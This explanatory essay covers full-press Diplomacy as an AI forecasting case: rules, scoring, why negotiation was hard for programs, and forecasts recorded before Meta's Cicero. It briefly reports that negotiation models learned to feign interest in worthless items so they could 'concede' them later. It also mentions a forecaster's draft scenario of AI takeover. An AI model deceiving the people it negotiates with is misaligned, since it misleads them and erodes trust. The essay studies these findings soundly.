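# Full-press Diplomacy as an AI forecasting case: expectations before 2022, Cicero's results, and later play by language models

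## The game of Diplomacy and how play is scored

Diplomacy is a seven-player strategy board game that Allan B. Calhamer created in 1954 and released in the United States in 1959. Each player commands one of the great powers of early twentieth-century Europe and tries to take over most of the map. The game has no dice. Players seldom get far alone, so they spend most of their time talking. They meet in private to propose alliances and plan joint attacks, but they may not keep their promises. Meta AI, Meta's research division, describes the game as a combination of Risk, poker and the television show Survivor.

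Researchers have written programs to play Diplomacy since the 1980s, but for decades they either played without communicating or negotiated in a formal code. Many people expected the full game, in which players talk freely in ordinary language, to remain too hard for programs for years, until Meta reported in November 2022 that its program Cicero had played it at a human level. How much that report proved depends on the rules, the time allowed for negotiation and the scoring method.

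### The board and the turn

The map divides Europe and its seas into 75 regions, of which 34 are supply centers. The seven powers are Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. According to Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), the sixth edition of the rulebook, each power starts with three supply centers, except Russia, which has four, and the other 12 start unoccupied. Each center supports one army or fleet, so players can build units when they gain centers and must disband units when they lose them. A player who controls 18 centers, a majority, wins outright. The only element of chance is the draw for countries.

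A game year has a spring turn and a fall turn, and both begin with negotiation. The rulebook allows 30 minutes before the first turn and 15 before each later one. Players may say anything to anyone, in private or in public, and no spoken promise or signed document is binding. Each player then secretly writes one order for each of their units, and all players reveal their orders at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighboring province or support another unit, and a fleet at sea can also carry an army across the water. Centers change hands only after the fall turn, so a unit that enters a center in spring and leaves in fall does not capture it.

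Promises matter in Diplomacy because players submit their orders simultaneously. Each player must commit every unit while the neighbors' orders are still secret, whereas a chess player sees the opponent's move before replying. The best evidence about those orders is often what the neighbors said a few minutes earlier.

### Why an attack needs a partner

All units have the same strength, and only one can occupy a province. When equal forces try to enter the same province, none of them moves. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Burgundy, an empty province that borders both Paris and Munich. If France orders its army from Paris to Burgundy and the German army in Munich stays put, the French army enters. If Germany also orders its army to Burgundy, neither army moves.

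France can break the standoff by ordering its army in Marseilles to support the move from Paris. The supporting army gives up its own move and adds its strength to the attack, so France enters Burgundy with two against one. But an attack on a supporting unit cuts the support, even if the attack fails. If Italy attacks Marseilles from Piedmont, France's strength drops back to one, the armies bounce again, and Germany keeps France out of Burgundy only with Italy's help.

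Suppose instead that a German army already holds Burgundy with support from Munich, giving the defense a strength of two. France attacks from Paris with support from Marseilles, which also makes two, and a tie leaves the defender in place. France began the game with only two armies, and its fleet cannot support a move into an inland province. However, England has an army in Belgium, which borders Burgundy. English support would make the attack three against two and drive the Germans out.

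So France asks England for the support, perhaps offering to leave Belgium alone in return, and England agrees. Then both write their orders. If England orders the army in Belgium to hold instead, the French attack fails because strength is tied at two against two, and France has wasted its turn. Worse for France, England could move that army into Picardy, next to Paris, while the French are busy elsewhere. The rules don't penalize England for breaking its promise, so France can only remember the episode, warn the other players and be more careful next time.

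A lie can also do damage without a battle. In an example from Renegade Game Studios, Russia tells Germany that it will move its army out of Prussia, then orders the army to hold. Germany has ordered an army from Berlin into Prussia and a fleet from Kiel into Berlin, but neither can move.

Cooperation also has to be exact. An order to support a moving unit must name the exact move that unit makes. If a unit in Bohemia supports a move from Munich to Silesia, but the unit in Munich moves to Tyrolia instead, the support fails. Two players therefore have to agree on the same unit, destination and turn, and a program that negotiates in English has to get these details right as well as sound friendly. Anthony and colleagues add that the designer built the game so that nobody can win without help from others, although only one player can win outright. The eventual winner usually has to turn on those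 helpers at some point.

### Conversation, silence and the clock

*No Press Diplomacy* (2019), a study of programs that play without messages, distinguishes games in which players exchange private messages, games in which every message is public, and games with no messages. Players call the first kind full-press Diplomacy and the last kind no-press Diplomacy. In no-press games, players can still signal through their orders. For example, a player can support a neighbor's unit without asking, since the rules do not let the neighbor refuse, and the neighbor may well read the support as an offer of alliance. But players cannot explain a future plan, ask a question or make a promise, so success in no-press play is little evidence that a program can negotiate.

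Full-press games differ in how much time they allow for negotiation. Players who meet around a table have 15 minutes per turn under the rulebook, while a negotiation period online or by post can last a day or more. Cicero's league played blitz games, which are much faster. Each round of negotiation lasted only five minutes, according to a reader of the forum post *Meta AI announces Cicero*.

Each five-minute negotiation period gave a player an average of 50 seconds for each of the six others. The league's games stopped at the end of the game year 1908, which allowed at most 16 periods, or 80 minutes of negotiation. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that Cicero sent and received an average of 292 messages per game. Over 16 periods, that is about three messages exchanged with each player per period.

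Blitz players have to negotiate and work out their orders in the same five minutes. That is enough time to ask for support into Burgundy and get an answer in three short messages, but it leaves little time to compare two neighbors' accounts of the same conversation, question a player whose story has changed, or talk someone out of an alliance that has lasted several game years. In a game with day-long periods, people can do all of this and also spend an hour checking their tactics. Blitz players will probably make tactical mistakes that a computer avoids. Blitz therefore seems likely to make conversation matter less and quick calculation matter more, which favors a program. This argument has limits, since a program would also have more time to compute in a slow game. Still, a strong blitz result is not direct evidence of how the same program would do over weeks of correspondence.

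### How games end, and what a draw is worth

Under Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), the previous edition of the rulebook, a game ended when one power reached 18 centers and won alone (a solo), or when the players agreed to stop and the survivors shared equally in a draw. The 2023 edition also allows games of a fixed number of turns or hours, in which whoever has the most centers at the end wins.

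Solos are uncommon in serious play. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, explain that experienced players often coordinate to stop anyone from reaching 18 supply centers. *How to Play Diplomacy* (2018), a player's guide, notes that tournaments also have to fit into a weekend, so organizers end games at a set game year, before most players have had time for a solo. The great majority of tournament games end in draws, so organizers need a way to distinguish between them.

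Draw-size scoring splits the points equally among the survivors. The sum-of-squares score, which most AI research on the game uses, looks at how many centers each player holds at the end. If $C_i$ is player $i$'s count, that player's score is

$$s_i = \frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}$$

where the sum runs over all seven players. The formula applies only when nobody has won outright. A solo gives the winner 100% and everyone else zero.

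If a game stops with center counts of 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0, the squares are 100, 64, 36, 25, 9, 4 and 0. They sum to 238, so the leader scores 100/238, or 42.0%. The table compares the sum-of-squares scores with the equal split and with shares proportional to centers, a method the website webDiplomacy formerly used.

| Final centers | Square | Sum-of-squares | Proportional share | Equal split among survivors |
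|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 42.0% | 29.4% | 16.7% |
| 8 | 64 | 26.9% | 23.5% | 16.7% |
| 6 | 36 | 15.1% | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 25 | 10.5% | 14.7% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 9 | 3.8% | 8.8% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.7% | 5.9% | 16.7% |
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Squaring favors the leaders heavily. If the leader in this game took one more center from the player in second place, the counts would be 11 and 7, and the leader's score would rise from 42.0% to 49.6%. Under an equal split, the same capture would earn nothing. In the webDiplomacy forum thread *Moderate scoring systems*, a player complains that people with one or two centers have almost no reason to fight for survival, while strong powers fight over centers that hardly matter to the outcome. In the blog series *Tournament Scoring* (2020), the writer finds the system satisfying but concedes that it exaggerates small gaps. The scoring rule changes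 what good play is, which matters when comparing programs, and it can vary even within one study. Gray and colleagues generally used sum-of-squares, but in their anonymous games against people, the human host chose the system.

The scores in any game add up to 100%, so the average across the seven players is always one seventh, or 14.3%. Seven equally skilled players will not each get 14.3% in a given game, but if they play many games and draw their countries at random, each player's average will settle at that figure. It is the baseline for nearly every result on the game.

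The meaning of "twice the average" depends on whether the average includes the player being measured. The seven players' scores add up to 100%, so a higher score for one leaves less for the other six. A program that averages 25% leaves its opponents an average of 12.5% each, so it scores twice their average. But its score is only 1.75 times the 14.3% baseline, which is an equal share among all seven players. Doubling the baseline would take 28.6%.

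Players can also reach the same average score in different ways. A player who wins two games in seven outright and scores nothing in the other five averages 28.6%, as does one who draws every game and takes 28.6% of the points each time. *DipLLM* (2025), a study of a language model trained to play the game, therefore also sorts results into wins, finishes with the most centers, survivals and defeats.

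### What "human-level" can mean

Gray and colleagues called their no-press program human-level when it ranked in the top 2% of players on a popular website. Bakhtin and colleagues used the same term for Cicero, which played a different format against a different group of people. Readers can easily take "human-level" to mean any of four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

A program passes as human if the other players do not realize it is a program. Passing does not measure skill, since a human beginner can pass and still lose, but it matters for a fair test. The *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) explain that the Cicero team did not tell opponents in a particular game about the program, partly to see whether it could pass and partly because players might treat a known machine differently. In the team's earlier no-press experiments, some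 people had tried to identify the program so they could attack it, though they often failed. Passing is also much easier in no-press games, where players do not talk, than in games where the program has to hold conversations with six other players.

Beating the average player means scoring reliably above 14.3% against an ordinary field, which may include many casual players. Showing this takes many games because results vary widely. The program that Gray and colleagues tested played 116 games against people, and its average score still had a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. With a quarter as many games, the standard error would be roughly twice as large.

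To show that a program matches experts, it has to be compared with them, either at the same table or through a rating that accounts for the strength of the opposition. Raw scores can be misleading because they depend on who the opponents are. Seven equally good experts at one table each average 14.3%, so a program that scores 14.3% against six such experts has done something more impressive than one that scores 20% against beginners.

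A superhuman Diplomacy program would be reliably better than the best human players, scoring above 14.3% against six of them over many games. Superhuman play is harder to achieve and to interpret in Diplomacy than in chess. Each power starts with only three or four of the 22 units on the board, and tactical skill will not save it for long if the other six players agree to destroy it, so even the best player in the world has to persuade them to attack somebody else.

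## Theoretical reasons for thinking the full game would be hard

Programs had beaten the best human players at chess, Go and poker before any program could play full-press Diplomacy well. Researchers had reasons to doubt that the same methods would work for Diplomacy: it has more than two players, they negotiate in unrestricted ordinary language, and they don't have to keep their promises. These reasons are independent, so a program might overcome one obstacle and still run into another.

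### Self-play with more than two players

Many game-playing programs learn by self-play, in which they play against copies of themselves and adjust their policy, the rule that sets the probability of each action. Self-play works best in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Bakhtin and colleagues note that in any finite game of this kind, certain self-play algorithms converge on a policy that nobody can beat on average, if the game is balanced and the program has enough computing power and a large enough model.

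A program can learn rock-paper-scissors by playing against a copy of itself, without seeing a human play. If it plays rock too often, the copy learns to answer with paper, so the program has to play rock less. With a suitable algorithm, its average play settles at one third for each gesture. It then breaks even on average against any opponent, because no one can do better than chance against an even mixture.

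The guarantee no longer holds once players can gain by cooperating. Suppose France has an army in the Ruhr and Russia has one in Berlin. Both armies border Kiel and Munich, and Germany has one unit in each and orders both to hold. France can attack either center, but the attack succeeds only if Russia supports it. Say a successful attack gives France and Russia one point each and takes two from Germany. The table lists points in the order France, Russia, Germany.

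| | Russia supports attack on Kiel | Russia supports attack on Munich |
|---|---|---|
| France attacks Kiel | 1, 1, −2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| France attacks Munich | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −2 |

A program could learn this game by self-play, with one copy as France and the other as Russia. If each copy happens to pick Kiel 60% of the time early on, picking Kiel earns 0.6 points on average and picking Munich earns 0.4, so training pushes both copies toward Kiel until they never pick anything else. In a second run, the copies might happen to favor Munich early on and settle on that instead. Each program scores a perfect 1 with its own copy. But if the first program plays France and the second plays Russia, they score 0 every time, which is worse than the 0.5 they would average by tossing coins.

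More training would not help, because neither program is making a mistake that would show up in its own practice games. A program that plays with people has the same problem if they have settled on the other convention. This happens even though the points in every cell add up to zero, so a fixed total does not restore the guarantee when there are three players. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that in games involving cooperation, self-play without human data may fail with people even with infinite computing power, and they had seen it fail in Diplomacy without conversation.

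A further difficulty in games with more than two players is that a player who cannot win may still decide who does, and the others cannot calculate whom that player prefers. Loeb's *Challenges in Multi-Player Gaming by Computers* illustrates this with Nim, in which players take turns removing any number of stones from one of two piles, and whoever takes the last stone wins. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cat move in that order, and Ann faces one pile of one stone and another of two. If she removes either pile, Bob takes the other and wins. If she takes one stone from the larger pile, two single stones remain, so Bob must take one and Cat wins by taking the other.

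Loeb also gives a rough argument that nearly all three-player games are like this. Let $a$ be the probability that a position is a forced win for a given player, so that $1-3a$ is the probability that it is a forced win for nobody. If every position offers two moves, the mover has to choose between two different winners when neither move wins for the mover and the two moves do not hand the win to the same opponent. Setting the probabilities equal gives

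$$1-3a = (1-a)^2 - 2a^2$$

which simplifies to $a^2=a$. Since $3a$ cannot exceed 1, $a$ must be zero. The calculation treats the two moves as independent and assumes the same probabilities at every stage, which real games need not satisfy. It does suggest why a player at a crowded table gains so much from talking to whoever holds the casting vote.

Self-play can still succeed without a guarantee. It produced superhuman programs for multiplayer poker from scratch, although Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that this may be because poker players have few chances to cooperate. They do not count the team video game Dota 2 as an exception, because teammates could share information without limit, making each team equivalent to a single player. The argument also applies to programs that learn only from self-play. A program that learned human conventions from records of human games might avoid the clash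 over Kiel and Munich.

### Language without a list of moves

Loeb puts the number of distinct openings in Diplomacy at more than four quadrillion, compared with 20 in chess. Still, the rules define every legal order and settle what happens when orders conflict, so a program can compute the result of any set of orders it considers. No such rules define what a player can say or what effect it will have. According to *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), a study of Cicero's play, most messages concern moves, alliances or what a third player has said, but players can talk about anything. The same sentence may also win over one neighbor and annoy another.

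In principle, a program could learn what effect sentences have by talking to copies of itself. But self-play rewards the copies for the outcome of the conversation, whether or not they use words with their English meanings. If one copy writes "ball ball ball" whenever it needs support into Munich, and the other responds with the right order, both do well, but their private code would be useless with a human ally.

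*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem in a much simpler setting. Two players had to divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player saw only their own values for the items, which added up to 10 points, and both scored zero if they failed to agree. The researchers trained a model to imitate 5,808 human conversations, then had it practice against another model and learn from its scores. When they updated both models, the language drifted away from human language, so they froze the partner model and gave the learner one update on human conversations after every four updates on its scores.

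The most heavily optimized system also simulated how a conversation might continue before choosing each message. Against the plain imitation model, it averaged 8.3 points to its partner's 4.2. Against people, it averaged 4.6 to their 4.2. The plain imitation model had averaged 4.7 against people, so the extra optimization did not raise the program's own average. The optimized system got better terms when it reached a deal, but it reached one in only 57% of conversations with people, compared with 77% for the imitation model. It tended to repeat the same demand, which worked on the simulated partner, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing.

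This is good evidence that language drift happens and that researchers can limit it with human data. The remedy left a subtler version of the problem, since the program could still hold a conversation in English but had learned tactics that suited the wrong partner. The conversations were also short, with the human ones averaging 6.6 turns and involving one partner and one decision at the end.

A Diplomacy player negotiates with six others and has to keep every message consistent with the board, their own plan and all earlier messages. Bakhtin and colleagues call this grounding and point out that mistakes can multiply. A human who receives a muddled message may ask for an explanation, which gives the program another chance to make a mistake, or may ally with somebody else. Language models also imitate their own earlier messages, so one incoherent message makes another more likely.

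### Promises as cheap talk

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and does not bind the sender. Suppose England promises to support a French attack. France gains $g$ if it relies on the promise and England keeps it, loses $l$ if England breaks it, and gets zero by playing safe. If $p$ is the probability that England keeps its word, France should rely on the promise when

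$$pg > (1-p)l, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{l}{g+l}$$

If France would gain one center from success and lose two from betrayal, it needs to be more than two-thirds sure that England will keep its promise. The promise alone may not help much, because an England that plans to attack also has good reason to promise support. If honest and dishonest neighbors are equally likely to make the promise, hearing it does not change $p$. France has to estimate $p$ from other evidence, such as what England would gain by attacking, how it has treated other players, and whether its account matches Germany's.

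Cheap talk can be useful when players' interests align. In the example of Kiel and Munich, France and Russia want the same thing, so one message naming Kiel would solve their problem. Conversation can therefore make the full game easier than the silent one, provided the players share a language. The difficulty arises when interests partly conflict, as they usually do in a game with a single winner. France must also convince England that it will keep its own promises, and Bakhtin and colleagues stress how hard it is to build trust in a game where players learn to trust nobody.

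Practicing against copies of itself prepares a program poorly for human opponents. Loeb expected the copies to end up as allies even if the programmer didn't intend it. A program might reasonably trust a player whose advice looks sound, but a copy evaluates positions the same way, so it recommends exactly the moves the program already favors. The program would learn to treat players who give good advice as reliable allies, which a human opponent could easily exploit.

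### Programs that negotiated in code

For decades, researchers worked on forms of negotiation that didn't use ordinary language. In *DIPLOMAT, An Agent in a Multi Agent Environment*, Kraus and Lehmann (1988) described Diplomat, a program that made and answered proposals. They contrasted it with chess and checkers programs because it had to set intermediate goals and then either explain them to possible allies or hide them.

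*Evaluation of Suggestions during Automated Negotiations* (Kraus, Ephrati and Lehmann, 1989) explains how Diplomat handled offers. Players used a formal language of declarations, questions, suggestions and answers. England could propose an alliance with France against Germany, or Turkey could tell Russia that Turkey would attack Serbia and Russia would help by moving from Warsaw to Galicia. Diplomat quickly checked general offers, such as the alliance, and kept talking if it saw any chance of gaining from them. For a detailed offer, it filled in missing information, searched for a plan that included the proposed moves, estimated what each side would gain or lose, and compared the result with other plans. It also kept estimates of each player's loyalty and willingness to take risks.

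Kraus and colleagues tested Diplomat over 100 game seasons and judged that it played better than a very experienced player. They also reported that many opponents did not guess which power it controlled. In 92% of the 63 signed agreements they examined, Diplomat had correctly predicted whether its ally intended to keep the agreement.

These figures are hard to interpret. At two seasons a year, 100 seasons amount to about six games of the length that Cicero's league played, far too few to establish an average score. Kraus and colleagues also don't report how many agreements the allies kept. If allies kept nine in ten, a program that always predicted they would be kept would have been right 90% of the time. Diplomat did address the problem of cheap talk directly, but it avoided the problem of open language because every player had to use its code.

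Loeb made the same choice in the 1990s because he regarded natural language as a separate and difficult field and wanted programs by different authors to be able to negotiate with one another. In his protocol, France could threaten England with `IFF DMZ(PAR BRE MAR) THN PCE ELS NOT(PCE)`, which offers peace if Paris, Brest and Marseilles become a demilitarized zone and refuses it otherwise. Loeb reported that the protocol could express nearly all the concepts in real negotiation transcripts, though not off-topic remarks such as comments on the weather. Even so, he could not guarantee that two programs would interpret a message the same way.

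Starting in 2002, a group of programmers extended this language as part of a shared system for testing Diplomacy programs. DAIDE's *Diplomacy AI Development Environment Message Syntax* (2010) arranges it in levels, each of which includes the ones below. Level 10 covers peace and alliances, level 20 proposals for particular orders, level 80 accusations, level 100 conditional offers and level 130 explanations. Years into the project, few programs used even level 10, although the language was ready-made and avoided the ambiguity of English. This suggests that language was only part of the difficulty, but volunteers with little time may have found tactics more rewarding to work on.

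A fixed code also removes much of what people use to judge each other. An offer of peace looks the same whether it comes from a nervous beginner or a practiced liar, and players can't use charm to win trust. Success at negotiating in code is therefore weak evidence of whether a program could persuade people in English.

By the time Meta's team began publishing on the game, researchers already valued Diplomacy for this mixture of problems. Bakhtin and colleagues trace its use as a benchmark from Diplomat, through a 2018 paper by de Jonge and colleagues on the challenge of negotiating in the game, to a 2021 article in *Nature* by Dafoe and colleagues. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) argues for studying mixed motives, where players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, because problems of trust and commitment arise only there. Its examples of research on alliance politics include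 the no-press Diplomacy studies of 2019 and 2020. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) makes a similar point about popular tests of pure cooperation, such as the card game Hanabi, in which teammates share a goal and so have no need to bargain or to wonder whether a promise will hold.

### From how people win to what a program needs

None of these arguments shows that a program must understand people the way people understand each other. That conclusion also requires assuming that a program can win at Diplomacy only as people do, by working out what others believe and want. Bakhtin and colleagues come close to making this assumption when they write in their introduction that effective negotiating programs must understand a partner's beliefs, goals and intentions.

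If "understand" means predicting what other players will do and choosing messages that change it, the claim is nearly true by definition. If it means having a person's broad grasp of motives and social life, the claim is much stronger and may be false. Chess players rely on judgment built up over years, yet programs beat them by searching far more positions than anyone could. In a closer example, models trained by Lewis and colleagues learned to feign interest in an item that was worthless to them so that they could "concede" it later. The researchers describe deceit as a complex skill that requires hypothesizing about another's beliefs and that children learn relatively late. But the models were small networks trained only to imitate conversations and score points. Either they had acquired some version of that skill or the tactic does not need it.

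The chess comparison has a weakness, though, because Diplomacy players, unlike chess opponents, can ask a program to explain its moves. An ally can ask why its fleet is in the Channel and may leave the alliance if the answer makes no sense. This makes a program's shortcuts harder to hide, especially in a long conversation.

A high score cannot settle the question, because a program could earn it with or without understanding. A better test would run the same program in two sets of games against similar players, once with its normal messages and once with polite but empty ones. Complete silence would be a less fair comparison, because people may attack a player who never replies. If the scores were the same in both sets, the program would be winning by tactics. A sharp drop with the empty messages would show that conversation mattered, and researchers could then check whether people changed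 their orders after reading the program's messages and whether the program could predict which promises people would break. They could also repeat the games with day-long negotiation periods, in which a program that relied on shortcuts should score lower.

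## Forecasts recorded before Cicero

Before Meta announced Cicero on November 22, 2022, very few people had written down when they expected AI to solve full-press Diplomacy. The known forecasts come from four people and one website, and some of them barely qualify as forecasts.

Noam Brown, a computer scientist on Meta's Cicero team, described his 2019 expectations only after the program succeeded. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, remarked on the difficulty of the full game in June 2020. Yoram Bachrach, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, answered a question about it in an article in February 2021. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, included the game in a year-by-year scenario in August 2021. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, opened the question *When will AI first be revealed to be superhuman* (2022) four months before Meta announced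 Cicero.

| Forecaster | Date | Event | Expected timing | On record before the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | 2019 | Success at the full game | About ten years | No, first reported in November 2022 |
| Branwen | June 2020 | Programs that negotiate in natural language | None given | Yes |
| Bachrach | February 2021 | Programs that negotiate in natural language | None given ("early days") | Yes |
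| Kokotajlo | August 2021 | Play as good as human experts' | 2025 | Yes |
| Metaculus users | From July 2022 | Superhuman play | Median of December 4, 2026, as of November 2025 | The question, but not this median |

Only Kokotajlo's entry has a date for human-level play and a written record from before the result.

### Brown's decade

The ten-year figure comes from *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* (2022), a news story that USC ICT, a research institute at the University of Southern California, republished six days after the announcement. Brown told the reporter that when he started on the project in 2019, he thought success would take a decade. The idea of an AI that could talk strategy with people, negotiate and build trust had "seemed like science fiction."

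Brown explained the choice of game in a February 2023 interview on the podcast No Priors, *The bot Cicero can collaborate, scheme and build trust with humans*. AI was advancing quickly in 2019. OpenAI had released the language model GPT-2, and programs had beaten expert players at the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2. Researchers were discussing what the next benchmark should be, and some suggested Hanabi, Werewolf or Settlers of Catan. Brown thought Catan was too easy because five people could probably crack it in a year. He wanted a game that would need fundamentally new techniques, so the team looked for the hardest one they could think of and chose Diplomacy.

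Brown says the team chose the game for its difficulty, which makes it believable that he thought the goal was far off. But "science fiction" is a loose phrase. In the same interview, he uses it for how most people in 2012 saw artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-level abilities. He also doesn't say what would have counted as success in 2019. Beating the average player in fast online games is much easier than beating champions in slow ones, and a decade might have been his estimate for either.

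It is also unclear how sure he was. Suppose he meant that the chance of success by 2029 was 50%, and that each year without success left the same chance for the next one. His probability of success within three years would then have been

$$1 - 0.5^{3/10} \approx 0.19$$

or about one in five. If he thought instead that the team needed several breakthroughs, each depending on the one before, he would have put the chance of such an early success much lower. "A decade" fits both views.

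Brown also remembers an expectation about the trial itself, telling No Priors that the team feared players would spot the program within five games, or even two. Diplomacy players are a small community, so word would spread, and people in later games would spend their time trying to identify the machine. He hoped for perhaps ten usable games before that happened. By his account, the program played all 40 games undetected. He may remember this expectation better than the ten-year one, because it was more precise and concerned an event much closer in time, but it too comes from an interview after the result.

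### Two remarks without dates

Branwen's remark is a single line in a list of links. He cited the no-press paper by Anthony and colleagues and added that natural-language Diplomacy agents "surely can't be too much more difficult" given the progress of neural language models. The paper appeared on June 8, 2020, and Branwen dates his remark to the same month. OpenAI had published GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2, weeks earlier. Branwen was also writing an essay on the scaling hypothesis, the idea that larger neural networks with more data and computing power will keep gaining abilities without fundamentally new methods.

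In 2020, Branwen put on record that he didn't regard conversation as a major extra barrier. The original wording matches what he quoted after Cicero came out, so the record is reliable. The forecast is incomplete, though, because he compared the difficulty of two problems without saying when anyone would solve the harder one. The timing also depends on whether a well-funded group tries, as he pointed out after the result. He also didn't address the problems of trust and private conventions, which better language models would not automatically solve.

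Bachrach, a member of the DeepMind team that wrote the paper Branwen had linked to, sounded more cautious eight months later. In an article reproduced in Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2021), he responded to the question of how close researchers were to an AI that could play Diplomacy while negotiating in natural language. He said the field needed progress in theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, and in how programs communicate their preferences, goals and plans. He then turned to the institutions of human society and said of all this work that "these are early days."

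*Human-level Full-Press Diplomacy (some bare facts)*, a post written on the day of Meta's announcement, dates Bachrach's answer to February 2021 and quotes it under the question of whether Cicero surprised people. The answer is good evidence that an expert saw important unsolved problems 21 months before the result, but weaker evidence about when he expected success. He was describing a research program much broader than one board game, and someone who expected success in 2023 could have called 2021 "early days" just as readily as someone who expected it in 2035.

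### Kokotajlo's scenario

Kokotajlo described the years from 2022 to 2026 one at a time, and a newsletter summary presented the result as his median expectations. For 2025, he wrote that after years of tinkering and gradual progress, AIs "can now play Diplomacy as well as human experts." He predicted that developers would train large language models on the game by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and adjusts according to the rewards it receives. The training would include many games against people, which would help counter the private conventions that self-play can produce.

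Kokotajlo's forecast is the most specific on record. It specifies a year and a comparison group, but not the length of the negotiation periods, the number of games or whether the experts would know they were facing a machine. Because it is a scenario, it also gives only one date for each event, which doesn't show how likely he thought earlier success was. If 2025 was his median, he thought there was roughly an even chance of success by then, but he could have given success by 2022 a 20% chance or a 2% chance.

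Kokotajlo expected very fast AI progress when he wrote the scenario. He later said that his median for AI timelines at the time was around 2029, and that his unfinished draft for 2027 had AI taking over. Even so, he placed expert-level Diplomacy four years away. Many AI researchers expected slower progress and might have chosen a later year, so his date doesn't represent what researchers in general believed. He also recalls that acquaintances at OpenAI and Anthropic told him the scenario seemed about right, but they were commenting on the whole story and may not have considered the Diplomacy entry.

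Kokotajlo edited this post after publishing it, adding material on world output and training compute after a reader's draft summary described the scenario as focusing on qualitative details. He probably did not alter the Diplomacy entry in hindsight. Anyone revising the forecast after November 2022 would have moved the date closer to Cicero's result, which he has acknowledged came sooner than he expected.

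One reader replied with a list of predictions for the same years, written in half an hour. The reader predicted that pretrained models would become distinctly useful for making sequences of decisions in interactive environments by 2023, and would compete with human forecasters on sites like Metaculus by 2025. The list didn't mention Diplomacy or any other game of negotiation. The reader may not have thought of it, since Diplomacy was a niche game and even people who enjoyed making detailed forecasts about AI had little reason to predict a date for it.

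### The Metaculus question

The Metaculus question opened on July 13, 2022, and asks when AI will first be revealed to be superhuman at the board game Diplomacy. Forecasters can enter dates up to January 2040 and assign the remaining probability to later dates. Meta's announcement of Cicero did not settle the question, because the program was compared with ordinary members of an online league and "superhuman" is a much higher standard. The title doesn't specify whether the players must be able to talk, how long they may negotiate or which humans the program has to beat.

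Two readings of the combined forecast survive from 2025.

| | August 31, 2025 | November 14, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | 98 | 98 |
| 25% chance by | September 26, 2025 | October 4, 2025 |
| Median | November 26, 2026 | December 4, 2026 |
| 75% chance by | September 12, 2028 | September 30, 2028 |
| Chance of a date after January 2040 | 5.0% | 5.3% |

In 75 days, the median moved back by eight days and the total number of forecasters did not change. On November 14, the combined forecast still gave a 25% chance that the event had happened by October 4, six weeks earlier. Metaculus was still accepting predictions, so the event presumably hadn't happened. Most likely, many of the 98 forecasters had never returned to update their forecasts.

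A rough correction shows how much this matters. Let $F(t)$ be the probability that the combined forecast gives to dates before $t$. If the event has not happened by $t$, the median of what remains is the date at which $F$ reaches

$$\frac{1+F(t)}{2}$$

If the probability is spread evenly between the dates in the table, about 27% of it lies before November 14, 2025. Excluding that portion moves the median to the date at which the original forecast reaches about 64%, which is around December 2027, a year later than the published median of December 2026. This correction accepts the rest of the forecast as it stands, though it may be less reliable because the forecasters had stopped paying attention. Still, December 2026 is clearly too early as a summary of what a forecaster should have believed in late 2025.

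Neither reading shows what users expected between July and November 2022, and that can't be worked out from the 2025 figures because later events could have moved the forecast either way. Cicero's success may have persuaded some people that superhuman play was near, while three more years without a superhuman program may have persuaded others that it wasn't. Metaculus set July 15, 2022, two days after the question opened, as the time for scoring one snapshot of each user's forecast, so its records probably contain an early median. That median would be valuable because nobody could have adjusted it later, although it would still concern superhuman play.

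The post from announcement day, *Human-level Full-Press Diplomacy (some bare facts)*, also cites related predictions on Metaculus and on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. If the Metaculus prediction was the question about superhuman play, it is a poor gauge of how surprising Cicero was, because a person could consistently have expected human-level play in 2022 and superhuman play in 2030.

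### Did forecasters in 2019 expect 2029?

After the announcement, Branwen wrote that the program's developers and "forecasters" had thought in 2019 that full-press Diplomacy would take until 2029. Adding Brown's estimate of a decade to 2019 accounts for the date. The forecasters are harder to identify, because the Metaculus question didn't exist until 2022 and concerns a different event, while Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 and chose 2025.

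Expert surveys don't provide a forecast for Diplomacy either. In the best-known survey from this period, AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, asked machine-learning researchers in 2016 when programs would manage 32 particular tasks. The games included Go, poker, StarCraft and Angry Birds, but not Diplomacy. Another task was telephone banking, in which a program would have to hold a useful conversation with a customer. None of the tasks combined open conversation with a contest in which players can break promises, so the answers can't be converted into a date for Diplomacy.

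Research funding is a less direct clue. USC ICT mentions that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds research for the US military, also had a program trying to master Diplomacy. This suggests that the agency didn't consider the goal hopeless, but it doesn't imply any particular date, because an agency might fund a project with a 10% chance of success or one it expects to take ten years.

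The only remaining source for the 2029 figure is Brown's own memory. His colleagues may well have agreed with him, since he told No Priors that the whole team was aiming high, but that would not show what forecasters outside the team believed. The evidence supports only the claim that Brown, a leading member of the project, recalls having expected it to take about ten years.

### Hindsight and selective recall

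People who know how something turned out tend to misremember what they expected, and they often have reasons to prefer one version. A researcher's achievement looks greater if the goal once seemed ten years away, and a commentator looks wiser for having called it easy. Both can misremember without being dishonest, and only a dated record can show by how much.

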